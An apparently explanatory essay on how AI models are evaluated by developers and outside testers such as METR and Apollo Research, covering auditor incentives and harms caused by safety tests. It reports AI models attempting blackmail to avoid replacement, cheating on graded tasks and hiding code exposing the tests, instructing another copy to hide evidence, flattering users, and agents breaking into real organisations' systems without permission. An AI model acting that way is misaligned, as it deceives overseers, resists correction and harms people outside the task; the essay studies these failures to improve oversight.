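Anthropic's own staff made some of the most striking discoveries about Opus 4. They gave the model emails implying that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared its values. The staff also noticed that an early version sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's experiments. They traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment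 in the training data.

### When competitors test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's released models. They used each other's public APIs and relaxed some safeguards for the tests. This was second-party testing, because each company needed the other's agreement. A competitor has far more money and staff than a nonprofit, and a commercial reason to look for faults. It also has a reason to be polite when the other company is writing a report on its models.

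*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models and compares them with its own. An auditing program based on Claude held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model and 250 longer ones. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events, and a simple direct request was usually enough.

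OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models followed their standing instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and their accuracy on the rest was still low.

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, though some scenarios, including tests of whistleblowing by the model, were new to it. This doesn't establish that OpenAI's testers had already found how readily GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack, because a company can make misuse a research priority without measuring this. Anthropic said that OpenAI's tests gave it new evidence, but didn't say which faults it hadn't known about.

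OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after the testing ended and said it was better on sycophancy, made-up facts and misuse. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse. A month is a short time to develop a model, so much of this progress may have been under way before either company saw the other's results.

In its May system card, Anthropic reported no serious sycophancy in Opus 4, after tests that included simulated users with delusions. In August, Bowman and colleagues reported that in the exercise, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to encouraging such users. The models typically began by suggesting that the user seek help, then became more supportive when the user ignored the advice. Anthropic tested the same model both times, so the change in scenarios probably explains the different results. This suggests that a company's own testers can sometimes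 find what they missed by changing the test.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Contracted testers can also check a company's argument without testing the model again. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and similar models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with one review by an internal team and another by METR.

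METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning.

Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

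This is the clearest of these cases in which outsiders revealed a developer's mistake. METR could not have found the error by sending the model more requests. Anthropic had the necessary records but had not examined them closely enough until METR asked a question.

METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were accurate. It received permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers.

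METR eventually agreed that the risk was low, but it had significant objections to Anthropic's reasoning. It thought that Opus 4 might learn to recognise a test without writing anything about it, so good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was weaker evidence than the company claimed. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty a model would have in sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

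An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of these were new, so more than 11 of the original issues did not appear in the final version.

Later reviews followed a similar pattern. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR saw five passages that the public report omits and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research twice, and expected the company to change the public version. In each case, METR described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. These appendices make it easier to follow what changed during a review, which is difficult in most of the other cases.

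### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability when it evaluated the model in June 2026, but it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it.

METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon, the length of task Sol completes half the time, depended on how METR scored attempts in which it detected cheating.

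| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is below 50 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 50 hours. Leaving out the four attempts gives a rate of 50% and a horizon of exactly 50 hours, but that estimate is based on only six attempts.

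After METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the scoring methods is fully satisfactory. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating.

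OpenAI already knew that Sol broke rules, and had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR had also detected many cases of cheating by GPT-5 a year earlier, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR's tests of Sol added details of particular tricks and a comparison with other models. METR's post mentions no change that OpenAI made to the model in response.

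METR's main conclusion was that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and so Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR's own measurement was unreliable, so it based this conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but it isn't an independent check on OpenAI's scores.

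Apollo Research, a second outside tester, compared Sol with earlier OpenAI models and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, according to *A Science of Scheming*, its web page of assessments. This is compatible with METR's finding, since a model can cheat often on coding tasks without pursuing secret long-term aims. But either result alone would give readers a misleading impression of Sol.

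### A study of four companies

METR has also tried assessing companies' internal use of AI, rather than a single model before its release. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

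None of the four companies could have done METR's study alone, because none can normally inspect its competitors' internal models. METR combined its own tests with public sources and information from the companies, including incidents that their staff had found. For each company, part of the report therefore repeated what it already knew, but the evidence from the other three was probably new. METR gave each company a private report on its own systems, so the public can't tell which findings surprised the companies or what they changed.

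### The internal doubts about GPT-4o

Internal testers can notice a problem and still fail to stop a release. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

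OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win users' approval.

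Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were staff and not contractors, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update over these doubts, but released it because of the good scores and the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI mentions no outside test of the update, so the case can't show whether contracted testers would have done better. Outsiders with only the same vague unease would have found it even harder to persuade managers, but a ready-made test for sycophancy might have given them a measurement that managers could not easily dismiss. Still, OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, and companies are unlikely to hire outsiders for every small update.

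Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch and give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes address the immediate failure, but they depend on managers accepting a tester's judgement when the measured results look good, which they failed to do in April.

### Are insiders better at elicitation?

In a second-hand account from 2024, an employee of one AI laboratory said that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at eliciting abilities from its own models. An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but the company's advantage is plausible because a developer's staff have used the model for months, know which prompts and tools suit it, and can give it far more computing power than a small nonprofit can afford.

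Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models support the point about skill. Its researchers used software they had built for Claude, with tool requests written into the text of the conversation instead of sent through OpenAI's own system. This almost certainly caused the clear errors with tools that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of all transcripts. The researchers also could not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, and they left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools.

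Another test measured whether a model could secretly complete a harmful task alongside a harmless one. This test did send tool requests through each company's own system, but the loss of hidden reasoning still affected it. Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own software. If one of the best-funded laboratories can underestimate a competitor's models this way, so can a nonprofit that has a few days to test an unfamiliar model.

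METR also compares its elicitation with the developer's. Its list of assumptions for Anthropic included the assumption that METR had enough access to elicit performance close to the best Anthropic had seen internally. An outside tester would have little reason to ask for this if it expected to elicit better performance than the developer's staff.

Still, a model can sometimes do more than its developer's best result shows. METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. Anthropic had published no results from such a set-up, and METR did not run one either. METR thought it was too expensive and impractical to be more than a minor concern for sabotage.

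Skill in elicitation matters most when the question is whether a model has a particular ability, and less when outsiders look for mistakes in an argument. A less skilled tester can also help by looking where the developer's staff don't, since a developer's own tests may concentrate on faults that its earlier models had. Similarly, one of OpenAI's tests of Claude replayed conversations that people had devised to expose weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but the test may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.

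The complaint about slowness is partly fair. METR's review of the sabotage report took from 20 August to 28 October 2025, while the models were already on sale. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination between laboratories to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organisation. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would often work better. But the complaint about slowness conflicts with the complaint about weak elicitation. Outsiders usually have only days with an unreleased model, and a developer that wants them to elicit more has to let them start earlier or wait longer.

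### Why the cases give no detection rate

A tester's detection rate is the share of a model's faults that the tester finds. Nobody can calculate it from these cases, because nobody knows how many faults the models had. A fault that both the company and the outside testers missed is counted only if someone discovers it later, as ChatGPT's users did with the flattering update. The investigations after the 2026 incidents have the same limitation, because they began with known failures.

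The cases are not a representative sample either. Developers choose which models outsiders test before release, and can often influence what the testers publish. In METR's study of four companies, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. None did, but if a company withdrew from a similar study, readers might not learn of it.

People also pay more attention to alarming results. Apollo Research lists 16 assessments from August 2024 to July 2026, 12 of them of OpenAI models. Six of its short summaries are reassuring, and nine mention a troubling ability or behaviour. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the remaining model, Claude Opus 4.6. A writer looking for an example will probably choose the early version of Opus 4, where the findings included worms and forged documents, over GPT-4.5, which Apollo thought posed less risk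 of scheming than an older model. Someone who counted only the well-known cases would conclude that outside testers find something alarming far more often than they do.

Companies could make a rough estimate possible by recording their own findings before they see the outsiders' report. Suppose the internal team lists 40 faults, the outsiders list 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The outsiders have found 16 of the internal team's 40 faults, or 40%. The internal team has found 16 of the outsiders' 20, or 80%. If the two teams searched independently, and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

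*internal findings × outside findings ÷ findings on both lists*

which is 40 × 20 ÷ 16, or 50 faults. Together the teams found 44 different ones, so about six remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

In practice the estimate of undiscovered faults would probably be too low. Some faults are much easier to find than others, so both teams tend to find the easy ones. Developers also brief outside testers, who then look where the company has already looked. Both effects increase the overlap between the lists, which lowers the estimate. Even so, the lists would show which faults only the outsiders had found, and readers would no longer have to rely on a company's later statement that it already knew about a fault.

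No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving an internal team and a contracted team the same model, access and time, then comparing what they found. The two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report came fairly close, since an internal team and METR examined the same document, but METR had a draft of the internal review while working on its own review.

Researchers could also plant faults in a model, so that they know what there is to find. Anthropic has tested its auditing methods this way, and both human and AI auditors found the planted behaviour. METR was not surprised, because the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, and some auditors could see the training data. It doubted that the result showed Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated faults. To compare internal and contracted testers, researchers would need to plant faults that are harder to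 find, since both teams would probably find the easy ones.

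## Does being paid or invited by the developer bias the tester?

A developer that picks its testers, pays them or gives them access also gives them reasons to go easy on its models. In other industries, researchers have found that such incentives can badly distort what auditors report. Nobody has published proof that a contracted tester changed a safety finding about an AI model to please the developer, but very few people are able to check.

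### How dependence can soften a test

Testers can soften a test without writing anything false. They might skip a follow-up experiment, spend less effort on elicitation, accept the company's explanation of an odd result, or describe a worrying result in milder words. Each of these can also be an honest decision, so testers may not notice what influenced them.

| Route | How it could soften a test | Does it remain if the developer pays no fee? |
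|---|---|---|
| Choice of tester | The developer invites testers whose earlier reports it liked | Yes |
| Repeat work | A critical report may cost the tester its next contract | No |
| Other business | The tester also sells the developer something else, such as training data | Yes, if that business continues |
| Shares | A former employee of the developer still owns part of it | Yes |
| Later jobs | The tester's staff hope to work for the developer | Yes |
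| Access | The tester needs to see the developer's next model | Yes |
| Shared outlook | Testers and developers come from the same circles and worry about the same dangers | Yes |

Refusing a fee closes only one of these routes completely.

The choice of tester can bias results even if every tester is honest. Suppose ten firms differ in how strict they are, and a developer hires only from the five most lenient. Each firm hired reports its honest judgment, but the published reports are milder on average than if all ten firms had written them.

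Other business with the developer may bias a tester. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Similar questions arise about Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, and about Accenture.

Testers who own shares in the developer are a particular problem in AI because testing organisations need people who know how developers build models, and many of those people have worked for a developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. A tester who still holds shares could lose money by finding a serious fault in the developer's model.

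The need for access affects unpaid testers as much as paid ones. Elizabeth Barnes, writing as the head of METR, disclosed that developers gave METR free use of their models for its evaluations, and that several also gave it free use for research outside those evaluations. METR still receives what it calls "significant free tokens" (the units of text by which developers charge for their models). A developer that disliked a report could stop supplying them, which would leave METR with less to study and less work to show its donors.

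Bias from a shared outlook is the hardest kind to observe. METR's head used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People with that background know what to look for, and few others do. But if testers learned which dangers matter from the same colleagues as the developer's staff, both groups may overlook the same things. Former employees are not always lenient, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has criticized the terms that testers get.

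### An invented example: the cost of a critical report

Suppose a small testing firm finds something alarming in a developer's model and hopes for $5m of future work from the same developer. It has a 90% chance of getting that work if it writes a mild report, but only 60% if it writes a critical one. The critical report therefore costs the firm 30% of $5m, or $1.5m, on average.

The firm also has to consider what would happen if someone discovered that it had softened its report. It gains from softening if

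*drop in the chance of future work × value of that work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure*

If exposure would cost the firm $20m in lost clients, softening pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 7.5%. A firm worth only $6m can't lose more than that, so softening pays whenever the chance is below 25%. A small firm therefore needs closer checking than a large one with the same contract.

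How much a testing firm loses if it is caught being lenient also depends on who its other clients are. Insurers and governments want accurate reports and would leave a firm they could not trust. Other developers might not mind, and some might prefer a tester known to be lenient.

Few testers would make this calculation deliberately, and many took up the work because they worry about AI. The incentive can still shape the field, because a firm that loses contracts after writing critical reports will shrink while more agreeable firms grow.

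### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence of how much such incentives matter is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories got their pollution audits and measured the effect. The paper calls the auditors third-party, but the factories chose and paid them, so they were second-party testers.

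Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But under the usual system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors working at the usual price were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

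The sample contained 473 factories around two large cities. The researchers left about half of them under the usual system and put the rest, chosen at random, under a new one:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
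- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

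Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, the dirtiest ones most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Factories knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' may reflect a real difference in pollution. But this doesn't easily explain the clustering, because cleaning up for a visit would be unlikely to put so many readings in the same narrow band.

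Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that reports under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. Because the firms were the same, the difference came from the terms they worked under, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

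The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A better-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the work. With checks alone, auditors could still win more work by being known as lenient. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings. Even with all the changes in place, some false reporting continued. 39% of auditors' readings for airborne particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

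### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

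Both agencies rated the same companies, so the difference can't come from one agency having safer clients. But the payments weren't randomly assigned, and a company that brings an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that are hard to rate. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one credit rating agency. The team that monitored complex bundles of debt judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. A tester's distance from the client can evidently affect accuracy even within a single firm.

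### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their testers and often pay them, as the factories did with their auditors. Giving testers too little time to run their tests is like paying auditors too little to cover their readings. In both cases, the audited company gets a respectable document on terms that make careful work almost impossible.

A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. But AI testers often have neither a settled measurement, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, nor a numerical limit. Two honest testers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and a third person may be unable to tell which, if either, was too lenient.

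This makes re-checking less effective. Suppose someone re-checked 20% of the invented firm's reports, as in Gujarat. If a re-check always exposed a softened report, softening would cost the firm an average of $4m (20% of $20m), which is more than the $1.5m it was trying to protect. If the evidence were open enough to interpretation that a re-check exposed only 30% of softened reports, the average cost would fall to $1.2m, and softening would pay again.

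An AI model is in one respect easier to re-check than a factory. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a saved checkpoint stays the same, so a second tester could run the same tasks on it months later. The developer would have to keep the checkpoint and let the second tester use it. Re-checking would work well for scores but poorly for judgements about what the scores mean.

Randomly assigning testers would also be difficult. Only one or two organisations may be able to run a good test of scheming or virology, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same readings.

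We should not expect AI testers to file false reports as often as Gujarat's auditors did. Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, whereas other researchers read and criticise reports by METR and Apollo Research. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same people report differently when the terms of their work change, so a tester's good character is not enough to ensure accurate reports.

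### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over hidden funding in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rather than a safety test. FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training.

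Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post that drew attention to the case, the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention the funding, and Epoch disclosed it publicly only on the day of the o3 announcement. The post also complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians.

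In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch said it had approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI.

Epoch admitted that it had made a mistake. Its contract restricted what it could say about OpenAI's involvement, and it had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Epoch said it should have insisted on the right to tell them, and promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who could see their work. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development. The project's leader believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the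 score until it had finished the held-back set and tested o3 on it.

Paying Epoch gave OpenAI problems and solutions that its competitors did not have. The contract also stopped Epoch from warning readers, so people who saw the score in December had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the questions. OpenAI ran the test itself, which made the announced score a first-party result. Nothing in this case shows that Epoch made the problems easier or that OpenAI faked its score.

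Even a small held-back set can reveal a large exaggeration. A model that can solve 25% of such problems should solve 12 or 13 out of 50, while a model that can solve 2% should solve about one. But 50 problems are too few to tell 25% from 20% with any confidence, so a modest advantage could go unnoticed.

The case also shows that disclosure can fail as a safeguard, because a tester's contract can prevent it, as Epoch's did. An outside tester of a dangerous ability could be bound by a similar contract, with far more at stake than a maths score.

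### Firms that sell training data and rank models

A tester that does other business with a developer may be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, examine companies that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. They cite Scale AI, which published rankings of models while OpenAI and Cohere were its customers. Such a company could design tests that suit its clients. If the same experts write its training examples and judge models, they may also prefer a model that has learned to answer as they do.

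The researchers simulated this second problem using two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as stand-ins for the experts at two rival companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Finally, both GPT-4o and Claude compared the two copies' responses to about 800 requests.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
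|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

Claude clearly preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers, while GPT-4o chose the two copies almost equally often. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of about 13% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 preferences between the judges. Without a neutral judge, the experiment can't show which judge was biased. If the copy trained on Claude's answers was better, Claude may have judged fairly and GPT-4o may have favored the copy trained on its own answers.

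The experiment shows that the choice of judge can decide which model comes out ahead. It doesn't show that this happens at real companies, and Bansal and Maini say they did not see the effect in Scale's rankings. The experiment compared the general quality of answers, not their safety. But a firm that wrote examples of good refusals for a developer, and later graded how well the developer's model refused harmful requests, could have the same problem.

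### Is there direct evidence of altered safety findings?

No contracted tester is publicly known to have changed a safety finding because it depended on the developer. Proving that one had would probably require the tester's drafts, its messages with the company, or a second test of the same model by a tester with equal access. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the first two and developers seldom arrange the third, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

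Some testers have criticised a developer and kept working with it. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo's later list of assessments includes Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its objections to Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, and Anthropic still gave METR early access to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. These cases are evidence against the idea that developers drop testers who criticise them, but they don't rule it out, because a tester that lost access would have no more reports to publish and readers might never learn why.

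Critics of the field also say that insiders have privately told them of being unable to criticise AI companies in public without losing access to models. These claims are anonymous and second-hand, so they deserve little weight on their own, but they suggest that some testers worry about access at least as much as about fees.

### Safeguards against bias

METR and Apollo Research have nearly opposite policies on payment. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. This is stricter than the earlier rule Barnes described, which allowed such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. METR says it reduces its other conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any that remain in its assessments of companies.

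Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argues that evaluators should get fair pay if the field is to grow into an established industry. To protect its results, Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from the contracts themselves. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

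Refusing fees and charging them are both defensible policies. A tester that refuses fees depends on donors, who may lose interest, and in effect it gives free labour to very rich companies. A tester that charges can hire more staff and is less exposed to changes in donors' priorities, but it also has to think about its next sale. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. That may help it grow, but it will still need developers to hire it so that it can pay its staff.

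A rule against fees that depend on results is necessary, but it leaves the main incentive in place. The firm in the invented example receives its full fee even if its report is critical, but it risks losing the next $5m, which no clause in the current contract can guarantee.

Recusal works well when an individual owns shares, but it does nothing about an interest that the whole organisation has, such as its need for access. In a small organisation, it may also remove the person who knows the developer's models best.

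Having several clients helps more. If the invented firm expected $1m of work from each of five developers, a critical report about one of them would cost it $0.3m on average. With $20m to lose from exposure, it would gain from softening the report only if the chance of exposure were below 1.5%, compared with 7.5% when all the work came from one developer. This assumes that the other four developers wouldn't avoid a tester known for harsh reports, but they might, because all of them would like mild ones. Money from governments or foundations avoids this particular weakness.

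Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a result, though they have to guess how much to discount it. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers, and that companies in both businesses separate their divisions as banks do. The developer would still choose who tests its model. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the testers instead.

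### Do outside testers give developers cover?

Some critics object to contracted testing even when the testers are honest. When a company names respected organisations in its system card, they appear to have inspected and approved its model. The testers usually have no power to stop a release, and some critics say they know of no company that has blocked or delayed a model because of an outside evaluation. On this view, the tests improve the company's reputation while requiring very little from the company.

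The critics also argue that developers should have to show that a model is safe before building it, since experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the present arrangement, a developer can proceed unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, which a tester with two weeks and limited access is unlikely to do. Some critics add that the money and talent spent on evaluations would have achieved more in a campaign for binding laws.

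Testers have partly addressed this concern by limiting what they claim about their work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. It calls for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, which METR did not yet have. METR's head later said in an interview that METR's work so far did not amount to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements gave the organisation no formal authority to raise an alarm. METR attached a similar warning to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

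Defenders of evaluations also argue that laws need working tests. A legislature can more easily require outside testing if competent testers already exist, and it can't sensibly ban models with a dangerous ability if nobody knows how to detect that ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already sets out cases in which developers need an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie note.

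The testers' caveats are honest, but they don't fully answer the criticism. Many more people see an organisation's name in a system card, or in news coverage of it, than read the organisation's own account of what it could not do. The developer therefore benefits from the name whatever the tester intended. The criticism applies most clearly to short tests that the company sums up in one favourable paragraph. It applies much less to METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which led Anthropic to revise the report.

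The claim that evaluations take effort away from campaigning for laws is harder to assess. Many people who design tests would make poor lobbyists, and without their work the public would have only the companies' own results. But testers could make it harder for developers to use them as cover by agreeing to appear in a system card only if the developer prints the testers' own summary of the work, including how long they had, what they could not examine and who could veto the text.

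## Who is responsible when a safety test itself causes harm?

To measure how well a model can hack, testers usually switch off some of its safeguards and tell it to break into a target that is supposed to be fictional. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during such tests, and models that the British government was testing took unauthorised action against real people. None of these organisations or people had agreed to take part.

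### OpenAI's own test

The attack on Hugging Face in July came from a first-party test. According to OpenAI (2026), its staff were running several models on ExploitGym, a public benchmark, inside the company's research environment. Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July, three days before a security alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

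OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs before the breach, which supports part of California's case against it.

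OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the attack.

The choice of tasks also contributed. There were 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI attributed the attack to its models' behaviour and gaps in its safeguards, and said the attack should never have happened.

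### Four developers and one contracted tester

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. All three happened in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs.

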